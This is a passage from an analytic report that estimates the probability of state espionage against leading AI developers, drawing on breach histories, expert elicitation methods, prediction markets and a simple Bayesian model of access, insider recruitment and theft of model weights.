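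What is known about a case can also change. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI first said the employee had planted the device "a few days" before the company found it. Prosecutors later alleged that he had recordings from throughout September. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company used the room for briefings with government officials, which would interest a state even if nobody there discussed algorithms.

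### Errors in both directions

If the entries are correct, the count of known cases is a lower bound for the companies on the list, because it leaves out undetected and undisclosed penetrations. In the NXP case, both detection and disclosure were delayed. The intruders reportedly stayed for more than two years and were discovered only because investigators of a break-in at an airline noticed traffic to NXP. The Dutch newspaper NRC made the case public nearly four years after the intrusion ended. In the Nvidia case, officials briefed the US president about a year before the report appeared, and Jensen Huang had received no official warning, according to Swan and colleagues.

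Dividing the annual rate by the share of penetrations that become public corrects for the missing cases, as in the basic equation. If half became public, the rate for the twelve companies would be 6.7 per cent a year. At that rate, five developers would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one penetration over four years. If a fifth became public, the rate would be 17 per cent and the chance 97 per cent.

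Other effects make the known rate too high as a guide to AI developers. The twelve companies are large and closely watched, so their penetrations may be more likely to become public. Eleven of them had to publish reports for shareholders throughout the period, and the twelfth, EMC, did so at the time of its case. Attributions can be wrong, and trivial infections count as penetrations. Most importantly, Microsoft's known rate is a lower bound on the true rate for Microsoft, not for Anthropic. If states were less interested in AI developers than in Microsoft, the true rate for AI developers could be below Microsoft's known rate.

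### "Better-defended companies have been breached"

Many people use these cases in a more direct argument: states have broken into companies with better security than AI developers have, so they must have broken into AI developers too. In Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, Aschenbrenner supports his warning about the labs with a list of known feats by states and other hackers, including modifying Google's source code. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an engineer took over 500 documents from Google, which most people regard as a security leader. (The talk calls the chip design "classified", but these were company secrets, not government ones.)

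The Google engineer's case is a poor example of this reasoning because Google is itself a leading AI developer, so the case is direct evidence about one of them. For other developers, the argument depends on their having weaker security and on three further premises.

Some evidence supports the claim about security. Edouard Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at AI labs smaller than companies like Google and Microsoft. Nevo said the same year that machine-learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure", partly because companies were rushing products to market and seldom audited the built-in software of graphics processors. But both remarks are more than two years old. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since hired a long-serving FBI official to run its corporate security and recruited from the CIA, and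 that Anthropic has hired intelligence staff to watch for insider risks. These measures should help against spies on the staff, but they don't show whether the underlying software has improved.

**Equal interest.** Intruders targeted the companies in the table in large part to reach somebody else. In 2023 they read American officials' email through Microsoft. After the RSA breach, someone used the stolen data to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. At Google, intruders sought both source code and the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. An AI developer also holds its users' private conversations, but its weights and algorithmic insights are a different kind of target. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argued in 2022 that states would increasingly target AI developers because of the technology's military and commercial value. Anthropic's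 share-sale filing now lists states among the threats to its data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Interest in the leading developers is probably high today, and may exceed interest in Texas Instruments or Oracle. It was presumably much lower before about 2023.

**Equal exposure.** Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees and products in most of the world's offices, which gives an attacker far more ways in than a small developer does. If penetrations rose in proportion to staff, a developer with 5,000 employees would have a twentieth of the rate of a company with 100,000, or about 0.2 per cent a year instead of 3.4. Size matters much less if a state picks its target and keeps trying until something works. The SolarWinds campaign looks more like this kind of targeting, because the intruders entered only about 1 per cent of the 18,000 organisations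 that had installed the backdoor, choosing the ones that interested them. Small companies are also exposed through their suppliers. People reached Mythos, for example, through one of Anthropic's contractors.

The table covers 16 years. At 3.4 per cent a year, a company has a 42 per cent chance of a publicly known penetration in 16 years but only 13 per cent in four. Applying the share of older companies that states have penetrated to young ones therefore overstates the chance by a factor of about three, unless the yearly rate for AI developers is much higher.

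An analyst can combine these differences by multiplying the rate. If states attempted entry three times as often, weaker security doubled their success and a smaller network halved it, the known rate would triple from 3.4 to about 10 per cent a year. That would give a single developer a 33 per cent chance over four years. With equal interest and security but a tenth of the exposure, the four-year chance would be 1.3 per cent. A capable state could probably enter an AI developer, but the likelihood that one did depends mostly on the number of attempts.

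### Access compared with theft of weights

Every confirmed case in the table supports the claim of any access, even if the intruders took little. For current access, the cases mainly confirm that detected intrusions can last from weeks to many months. The thefts of code from Google and designs from NXP are relevant to the collection of algorithmic insights, but a table of network intrusions will miss most insights lost in conversation. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible even for the weakest grade of attacker.

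The closest cases to a theft of current weights are those in which a company lost one of its best-guarded assets, which arguably happened at two of the twelve companies. Intruders stole the data behind RSA's login tokens and, in a separate case, a Microsoft key that was used in 2023 to forge access to customers' email. Over 16 years, that is a rate of 1.1 per cent a year for each company. If a model counts as current for six months, the chance of a publicly known theft of current weights from any of five developers would be about 3 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for any access over four years. Including undetected thefts would raise the 3 per cent, but the token data and the key were also tiny compared with a weights file of several terabytes, which may be harder to steal.

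Thefts on that scale have happened. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. It is unclear how much this raises the estimate for weights, because the F-35 data were spread among many contractors, while a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

The known leaks of AI models are closer comparisons but provide little evidence about espionage. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's Llama in 2023, which Nevo says the company was giving to almost anyone who asked. The second was a model from Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak is known to have involved theft by a state.

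Nevo gives a different reason to expect theft. If a chief executive were 98 per cent sure that each of 50 people with full access to the weights was trustworthy, the chance that all 50 were trustworthy would be 36 per cent. The 2 per cent is the doubt a manager might reasonably have about a colleague, not a measured rate of theft, and it is four times the share of compromised staff that Dean assumed in his estimate for AI 2027. The calculation is a good reason to give fewer people full access, but it is a poor estimate of how often someone has stolen the weights.

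## Structured expert judgment

Nevo's 2 per cent was one person's illustration, and most of the figures people quote about spies in AI companies are each one person's opinion. Structured expert judgment, or structured elicitation, collects estimates from several people under fixed rules, so that others can see where each number came from. Engineers and ecologists use it when they need a number but have too little data to calculate one.

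### From question to score

A typical exercise has six steps:

1. The organisers write a question that everyone will read in the same way.
2. Each expert answers privately, giving a range as well as a best guess.
3. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
4. Each expert privately revises the first answer.
5. The organisers combine the revised answers by a rule they chose beforehand.
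6. When the truth emerges, they score the experts.

Having experts answer privately stops the group from following whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. A precise question prevents experts from disagreeing only because they interpret it differently. For example, one expert might take "China has penetrated the labs" to mean any access, while another takes it to mean stolen weights. A better question would be: "Between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2026, did anyone working for the Chinese state gain unauthorised access to an internal system of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI?" The organisers would still have to decide whether a freelance hacker who later sold his access to the state counts.

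The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer a question, discuss it and revise their answers, and the final estimate is usually a plain average of the revised answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for averaging and for a second round, at least on questions whose answers people can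 later observe.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know the limits of their knowledge. Experts answer both the real questions and calibration questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give a low figure that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

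Suppose there are 20 calibration questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth should be below the range once, above it once, and in each half of the range nine times. An expert with exactly this record gets a calibration score of 1. Another expert gives ranges that are too narrow. The truth is below them four times, above them five times, in one half six times and in the other half five times. Her score is about 0.001, the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance.

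The organisers multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight. The second score usually varies much less between experts, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They set Cooke's weights using 80 per cent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness. The gain came from narrowness, as the combined ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weights but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. Mistakes in estimates of hidden espionage may never be corrected, so a narrow range in the wrong place would do more harm than a wide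 one. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default.

### Pooling three estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance that a state has entered a leading AI developer at 10, 60 and 99 per cent. The simple average is:

(10 + 60 + 99) ÷ 3 = 56 per cent

Another common method is to average the odds geometrically. The three odds are 1/9, 1.5 and 99. Their product is 16.5, and its cube root is 2.55, so the pooled probability is:

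2.55 ÷ (1 + 2.55) = 72 per cent

The results differ because the same change in probability produces a larger proportional change in odds near 0 or 100 per cent. A probability of 99 per cent is 39 points above 60 per cent, but its odds are 66 times as high. If the third expert said 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the simple average would hardly change, while the geometric average would rise to 85 per cent.

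The geometric method makes sense if experts give extreme figures only when they have strong evidence. It is risky when someone can claim near-certainty and never be proved wrong. Whichever method the organisers choose, they should publish the three original answers, because a reader who sees only 56 or 72 per cent would not know that the experts disagreed almost completely.

### What experts have rated

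Two RAND studies and the polls behind AI 2027 are the main published attempts to collect expert judgments on theft from AI developers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of people who work in national security, carried out for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

| Exercise | People | Form of the answers | Subject |
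|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 32 | Score from 1 to 5 | What one operation could achieve |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 20 | Yes or no, converted to a five-point scale | Which methods are feasible for each grade of attacker |
| Dean, November 2024 | 27 | Agree, neutral or disagree | Whether a state will steal weights before 2030 |
| Dean, January 2025 | 10 | Probabilities and other numbers | Spies, detection and security in future AI projects |
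| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 | Mostly multiple choice | AI's risks and benefits for national security |

None of these exercises produced an estimate of whether a theft or penetration has already happened.

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government information-security specialists. They considered 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and rated how feasible each was for each of the five operational capacities, on a scale of 1 (low) to 5 (high).

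Each score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he needs several more steps to reach them. If a theft required four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. High scores for individual methods therefore do not mean that a complete theft is likely, especially at a developer with better than average security.

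The procedure had some features of a structured elicitation. The experts gave initial estimates, then commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. But most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments, so the final scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND also disregarded claims that contradicted known cases, such as the claim that a type of attacker could not use a method it had already used several times.

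The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker grades of attacker. They disagreed more about physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what attackers at OC4 and OC5 can do. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the attackers that matter most in estimating state espionage. Eight methods scored 1 for all the weaker grades but higher for OC4 or OC5, so an error in those higher scores could change which attacks a developer defends against. The experts were even more divided about how often attackers use each method, which is more closely related to what has happened.

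For the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 people, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The participants judged 44 methods and rated human intelligence methods, such as bribery, as highly feasible at every operational capacity. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

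According to the study's methods chapter, participants gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale, though a later chapter describes the participants as rating from 1 to 5. If the conversion was linear, 15 yes votes out of 20 would become a score of 4. Such a score measures how many people agree, so a method can score high without being very likely to work. If all 20 thought an attack had a 55 per cent chance of success and answered "yes", it would score 5, but if they all thought 45 per cent and answered "no", it would score 1.

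Neither RAND study estimates how often states have tried, so the ratings cannot show how many thefts have happened.

### The polls behind AI 2027

Dean published the raw results of polls at two AI security events. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030". Four were neutral and two disagreed.

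The 78 per cent figure is the share of participants who agreed, not the probability of theft. If the 21 who agreed each put the chance at 55 per cent, the four who were neutral at 50 per cent and the two who disagreed at 10 per cent, the average would be 51 per cent. If the 21 each put it at 95 per cent instead, the average would be 82 per cent. The participants had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they were probably more worried about theft than other specialists.

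The question covers about five years, most of which were still to come when the participants answered. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance of theft by 2030, and thought the risk was the same every year, would put the chance of theft within the first two years at 30 per cent. If the risk rose as models became more valuable, the figure would be lower. Participants could therefore agree with the statement and still doubt that anyone had stolen weights by late 2026. In the AI 2027 scenario itself, the theft happens in early 2027.

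Ten participants who gave numerical answers at an online session in January 2025 estimated a 47 per cent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. This is the nearest thing to a published expert estimate of the detection probability, though it covers only the first month and detection by the government, not the company. They also estimated a 51 per cent chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the organisers selected staff to avoid this. For a Chinese project, the figure was 32 per cent.

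Dean gives one figure for each answer, not the individual estimates, so the 47 per cent could reflect ten similar guesses or a split between 5 and 90. He then adjusted some results to suit the scenario. Because the scenario involves closer government scrutiny, he raised the 47 per cent slightly and wrote that the government does find out within a month. This is legitimate in a scenario, but anyone using the poll as evidence should use the original number.

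### Surveys that left theft out

For the national security survey, conducted between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put more than 70 questions to 111 people, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. The survey could have filled part of the gap, but the published results include no question on whether a state has penetrated an AI developer or stolen its weights. Theft of weights comes up only in the open comments, as one of several dangers that poor cybersecurity makes worse.

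The survey does show why the steps of a structured elicitation matter. The researchers asked for an early, a middle and a late date for the arrival of human-level AI and of still more capable systems. Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a middle date later than the late one. A facilitator could have asked them to review their answers, but the researchers did not follow up with anyone and left the early and late dates out of some analyses. They recruited through professional networks, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI's risks.

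The Forecasting Research Institute, which advised on the survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly make forecasts about AI. LEAP does not appear to have published an estimate of whether a state has already stolen a developer's weights.

### Markets that pay out on an announcement

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Somebody has to decide whether the event happened. For theft of weights, the rule would normally require an official statement or credible press reports, so the contract would pay out only on thefts that become public. Leaving aside false reports and trading costs:

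price = chance of theft × detection probability × disclosure probability before the deadline

A price of 5 per cent could mean a 10 per cent chance of theft with half of thefts becoming public in time, or a 50 per cent chance of theft with a tenth becoming public in time. A trader who was certain that a theft had occurred should still sell at 10 per cent if she saw only a 5 per cent chance of an announcement. The price could also double without any change in the chance of theft, for example if a legislature passed a stricter reporting law.

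An analyst can partly correct for this. If a theft known to the developer had a 5 to 50 per cent chance of becoming public before the deadline, a price of 2 per cent would imply a 4 to 40 per cent chance of a known theft. That range would not include thefts the developer never noticed.

Scoring experts against public announcements causes the same problem. Suppose the true chance of theft is 40 per cent and one theft in 20 becomes public. An expert who answers 40 per cent will get an average Brier score of 0.16, while one who answers 2 per cent, the chance of a theft that becomes public, will get 0.02. Lower Brier scores are better, so the scoring would favour the second expert even though the first was right about the chance of theft.

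### Questions whose answers never appear

The main objection to expert judgment about hidden espionage is that nobody can find out who was right, or tell a knowledgeable expert from a merely confident one. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they soon see the actual weather, but someone who estimates the number of undetected spies may get no correction for decades, if ever. For example, Oscar Seborer's name became public more than 70 years after he spied at Los Alamos.

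One reply is to use calibration questions, as in Cooke's model. Organisers could ask experts to predict the median dwell time in Mandiant's next report, or how many zero-days Google will count next year. This would expose experts who are overconfident about computer security in general. However, these figures cover only intrusions and flaws that someone detected, so an expert could predict them well while knowing nothing about undetected ones.

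Proxy outcomes are observable events that depend partly on the hidden quantity. If many companies have old undetected intrusions, investigators should keep finding some that began years earlier, and random searches should reveal more than ordinary alarms do. Experts could forecast these results, as well as whether a particular company will detect an unannounced red team. The red-team forecasts are the most useful because the organisers know about the intrusion even if the company misses it. But they test judgment about friendly attackers, who may be easier to detect than the best state services.

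A third approach is to have experts predict one another's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for an estimate of the share of others who would agree. They chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes", and those who know it is not expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method selects it even if the majority says "yes". Across several kinds of question, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

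Suppose 30 per cent of a panel say that a state has copied a developer's weights, but the panel's average prediction was that 15 per cent would. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular. This would be meaningful if those who said "yes" knew of a secret case and realised that the others did not. It would also happen if they had all heard the same false rumour and thought they knew more than the others. The researchers could check the method because their questions had known answers, but the question about weights has no known answer.

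### Secrets, shared sources and incentives

Some experts may know of classified cases, but an ordinary average gives them little influence. If one expert on a panel of 20 has read a secret report and says 99 per cent, while the other 19 say 20 per cent, the average is 24 per cent. Normally the informed expert could explain her reasons to the panel, but here the law may forbid it. RAND faced a similar problem and accepted a few advanced methods of attack because several experts said that real cases existed, although there was no public evidence. Such testimony is a reasonable basis for listing what is possible, but a weaker one for counting cases, because readers cannot tell whether the experts had the same case in mind.

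Classified records are also incomplete. An agency with a source inside a foreign service may learn of intrusions that the victims missed, but even its files contain only the operations that somebody discovered.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence if they rely on the same sources. Suppose three experts each start at even odds and move to 80 per cent after seeing some evidence. If each saw independent evidence, each piece had a likelihood ratio of 4, and together they justify odds of 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. If all three read the same report, the right answer is still 80 per cent. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding experts. If the errors of 20 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of two independent experts.

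The three published exercises overlap, so they provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of their 44 methods of attack from the earlier RAND study, and two people co-wrote both. Dean also built his forecast on RAND's grades.

Experts' jobs can affect their answers too. Staff of AI companies may not want to admit to weak security, while people who sell or research security benefit when others think the danger is great. Even honest specialists tend to worry about what they know best. In the 2026 RAND study, some participants with a background in cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most of those with a background in intelligence considered essential for defending against states.

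Experts who care about their reputations also have an incentive to overstate the chance that a state has penetrated an AI developer, because a single confirmed case would refute an expert who says that this has never happened, while nothing could refute one who says that it has. Company staff are probably the main exception, since their employers would prefer a lower estimate.

### A panel on the four claims

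Nobody appears to have published a structured elicitation on any of the four claims about AI developers. A useful one would ask, separately for each claim, how often states try, how often they succeed, and how often victims notice. Splitting the question this way exposes contradictions. For example, an expert might say there is a 40 per cent chance that a state has copied the weights of a current model, but then estimate that there have been two serious attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. Those two attempts imply a chance of only about 10 per cent, so she would have to revise at least one of her estimates.

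The panel would probably be most confident about whether there has been any access, where the answer depends least on details, but experts also risk little by being confident there because nobody can disprove a "yes". For current access, experts could forecast the results of a planned random search and be scored within months. The question about systematic collection of insights would need experts who know human intelligence work, and only three of the 20 participants in the 2026 RAND study did. It would also need a threshold for "systematic", such as useful material reaching the state every month for a year.

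A panel could draw on the best outside checks when judging theft of current model weights, if developers let red teams try to copy a dummy file and withheld the results until the experts had predicted them. Experts who predicted those results well would deserve more influence on the estimate of actual theft.

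## Bayesian models of whether an AI developer has been penetrated

A Bayesian model can combine a panel's separate estimates of attempts, success and detection. It starts with a probability that the developer has been penetrated, based on how often states try and succeed, and then adjusts it for evidence, such as the lack of any confirmed case. Nobody appears to have published a complete model of this kind for AI developers, though several people have published probabilities without one.

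### Published probabilities

Coxon's 90 per cent is the best-known estimate. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, although he considers the matter serious. He accused no particular employee and acknowledged that he is not a specialist in security procedures. His figure would carry more weight if the talk came from colleagues who had seen evidence, but nothing in the article indicates that it did.

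Andreessen assumed that the labs were "fully penetrated" but gave no number. Aschenbrenner, who quotes him in Situational Awareness, predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and outsiders still cannot tell whether he was right.

Dean comes closest to a numerical model, and his figures imply that the leading American developer almost certainly has at least one spy. But he assumed the share of staff who are spies and multiplied it by the number of staff, so the near-certainty follows from his assumption.

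Questions about stolen weights on forecasting websites have covered only future events. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the median forecast was 65 per cent that someone would steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. Only six people had answered, and a leak by a careless employee would count. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50 per cent with three traders.

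In May 2026 a busier market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, gave a 41 per cent chance that a developer would announce before 2027 that hackers had stolen its weights. If at most half of such thefts were announced in time, that price would imply at least an 82 per cent chance of theft. The price was more likely too high, since people trade there with play money. Two accounts marked as bots had bet against an announcement, putting the chance at 18 and 25 per cent.

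### Inputs for a model

A simple model can estimate penetrations by hacking and through insiders separately:

hacking rate = states × attempts per state per year × success per attempt

insider rate = states × approaches to staff per state per year × success per approach

If penetrations occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−(hacking rate + insider rate) × years at risk)

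The table gives three sets of inputs for five leading developers taken together. A "borrowed" figure comes from other organisations, and an "assumed" one is a guess. None of the inputs is "measured", which would mean that someone had observed it at AI developers.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States making serious attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Hacking attempts per state per year | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Assumed |
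| Success per hacking attempt | 5% | 15% | 40% | Assumed |
| Approaches to staff per state per year | 5 | 10 | 20 | Assumed |
| Success per approach | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | Assumed |
| Years at risk | 3 | 4 | 5 | Assumed |
| Average stay of a hacker | 3 months | 6 months | 13 months | Low assumed, others borrowed from Mandiant's cases |
| Average stay of an insider | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | High borrowed from known American spies, others assumed |
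| Share of penetrations that supply insights regularly | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Chance that a penetration leads to theft of current weights | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | Assumed |
| Time a model stays current | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Assumed |

There is some evidence about how many states try to penetrate AI developers and how often. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials described AI labs to the House Intelligence Committee as an emerging target. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) names China, Russia and Persian Gulf states among the sources of the threat. China probably has enough people for the work. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state,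 though presumably many of them are not involved in stealing technology.

Official counts of espionage attempts are a poor guide to how many an AI developer faces. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema* reports that a US defence agency identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities in fiscal 2025, some 7 per cent more than the year before. That count leaves out attempts nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how many were serious or how many would have been aimed at a company like OpenAI.

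In the same article, a member of Google's security team says that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or seduction to get information, had nearly doubled in a year, with many aimed at AI staff. One Google engineer said that a woman approached him at a New York gym and turned up again near his hotel the next day. The security team later told him that she was very probably a spy. Approaches to AI staff may therefore be growing much faster than the official count suggests, although employees who have heard about honey traps may also report more encounters that are innocent.

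Dean's security ratings offer a rough check on the success rate. He expected the leading American developer to reach only the third of his five levels for protecting weights by the end of 2026. A developer at the fourth level would stop 95 per cent of attempts at OC4, the grade on RAND's scale for standard state operations. On his rating, more than 5 per cent of OC4 attempts to steal the weights would therefore succeed. Getting into any internal system is easier than stealing the weights, so 5 per cent is a sensible low value for entry.

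### Results for the four claims

With the middle inputs, the hacking rate is 2 × 1 × 0.15 = 0.3 a year and the insider rate is 2 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year. The expected number of penetrations over four years is therefore 1.6, and the chance of **any access** is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80 per cent.

**Current access** depends on how many intruders are inside on an average day, which is each rate multiplied by the length of stay:

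0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.35

The chance of at least one is 30 per cent. (It would be 28 per cent if the estimate allowed for the fact that insiders have had only four years to accumulate.)

For **collection of insights**, only 30 per cent of those intruders count, which leaves an average of 0.105 and a 10 per cent chance of at least one. States would also gain insights from conversations at parties and conferences, but this estimate covers only penetrations.

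**Theft of current weights** could involve anyone who was inside at some point in the six months since the model appeared. Their expected number is each rate multiplied by the length of stay plus half a year:

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.55

If each has a 2 per cent chance of copying the weights, the chance of theft is 1.1 per cent.

| Claim | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
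|---|---|---|---|
| Any access | 9% | 80% | More than 99.9% |
| Current access | 1% | 30% | More than 99.9% |
| Collection of insights | 0.1% | 10% | 99.5% |
| Theft of current weights | Less than 0.01% | 1.1% | 70% |

The probabilities fall from the first claim to the last in every column, though not always by much. The high inputs imply six penetrations a year, which makes the first three claims almost certain. Each high value is defensible by itself, but they are much less likely to all be right at once, and the same is true of the low values.

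### Silence as evidence

No state penetration of a leading AI developer has been publicly confirmed. How much this should lower the estimates depends on d, the chance that a penetration would have become public by now, which is the detection probability times the disclosure probability. If a developer has suffered either one penetration or none, a starting probability p becomes:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

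| Chance that a penetration would be public (d) | A 50% starting probability falls to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

The value of d depends on what the intruder does. A theft of frontier weights is relatively hard to hide, because terabytes have to leave a guarded store. If the US government learned of 47 per cent of such thefts, the chance Dean's poll gave for the first month, and half of those became public, d would be about 0.23. The absence of a public report would then lower a 50 per cent estimate to 43 per cent.

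An intruder who reads internal messages with a stolen password moves little data and looks like an employee at work. Even a company that notices may decide that nothing important was lost, as OpenAI did in 2023. If victims detect 20 per cent of such intrusions and disclose 10 per cent of those they detect, the probability that an intrusion is disclosed, d, is 0.02. The absence of a disclosure then lowers a 50 per cent estimate that a developer has been penetrated only to 49.5 per cent.

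The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against many penetrations than against one, because each penetration could have become public. If d is 0.1, the probability of no public case is 99 per cent with the low inputs, 85 per cent with the middle ones and 5 per cent with the high ones. An observer who at first considered the three sets of inputs equally likely should reduce the weight of the high set to 3 per cent. If d is 0.01, its weight falls only to 27 per cent.

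| Claim | Three sets weighted equally | After silence, d = 0.01 | After silence, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any access | 63% | 59% | 41% |
| Current access | 44% | 38% | 17% |
| Collection of insights | 37% | 31% | 7% |
| Theft of current weights | 24% | 19% | 2% |

In the last three rows, silence changes only the weights of the three sets, because current operations have had little time to become public. The theft estimate falls by the largest proportion because nearly all of the original 24 per cent came from the high set. Equal weights are a convenience, and giving the middle set more weight would change the figures.

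The recording device found at OpenAI could end the silence. Key4biz reports that prosecutors have said they have no evidence that the defendant acted for a foreign government. If an observer nevertheless saw a chance q that a state was behind the device, and counted a bugged room as access, the probability of any access would be:

q + (1 − q) × the probability without this case

With an invented q of 10 per cent, 41 per cent would rise to 47 per cent.

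### Which inputs matter most

The table shows a sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. It starts from the middle set of values, before any adjustment for silence, and sets each input to its low and high values.

| Claim | Middle answer | Input with the largest effect | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any access | 80% | Success per hacking attempt: 55–97% | Hacking attempts per state: 63–99% |
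| Current access | 30% | Success per approach to staff: 17–61% | Hacking attempts per state: 24–55% |
| Collection of insights | 10% | Success per approach to staff: 5–25% | Share supplying insights regularly: 3–19% |
| Theft of current weights | 1.1% | Chance that a penetration leads to theft: 0.05–5.4% | Hacking attempts per state: 0.8–2.9% |

Insiders make up a quarter of penetrations in the middle set but more than half of the intruders present on an average day, because they stay four times as long. Recruitment therefore matters more when estimating whether an intruder has access now than when estimating whether one has had access at any point.

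The ranking depends on how wide the ranges are, and the range for theft may be too narrow. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's view that China could probably steal the weights of a future, much more powerful model if it made this its top priority, even after the developer carried out a crash security programme. If half of all penetrations led to theft, the middle answer would rise from 1.1 to 24 per cent.

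A developer could narrow some of these ranges by running unannounced red-team exercises and planting a dummy weights file. Records of suspicious approaches to staff would help estimate how many approaches occur, but not how many succeed, because an employee who has been recruited is unlikely to report the approach.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A rate calculated from known breaches counts only penetrations that were detected and disclosed, so it is a mistake to treat it as the true rate. The twelve large technology companies had publicly known penetrations at a rate of about 3.4 per cent per company per year. At that rate, five developers would have an expected 0.68 public cases in four years. If one penetration in ten becomes public, the expected true number would be 6.8, and the chance of at least one penetration would be 99.9 per cent.

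An analyst who treated 3.4 per cent as the true rate would get 49 per cent instead. If she then adjusted for silence with d = 0.1, she would apply detection and disclosure a second time. She would expect only 0.068 public cases, think silence 93 per cent likely when the known rate makes it 51 per cent likely, and end up with 46 per cent. (The figure of 99.9 per cent still depends on AI developers being as exposed as those twelve companies, which is doubtful.)

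A person's starting probability may also already reflect the lack of announced cases. Coxon presumably knew that no developer had announced a Chinese spy when he said 90 per cent, so lowering his figure for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

News reports can also lead readers to count the same evidence more than once. The articles by IANS and Key4biz both summarise The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026), so a reader who raised the estimate after each of the three would be counting one investigation three times. Someone who used that investigation to choose the number of attempts, then raised the result because spies are reportedly more active, would be counting it twice.

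### Rivals' rapid progress

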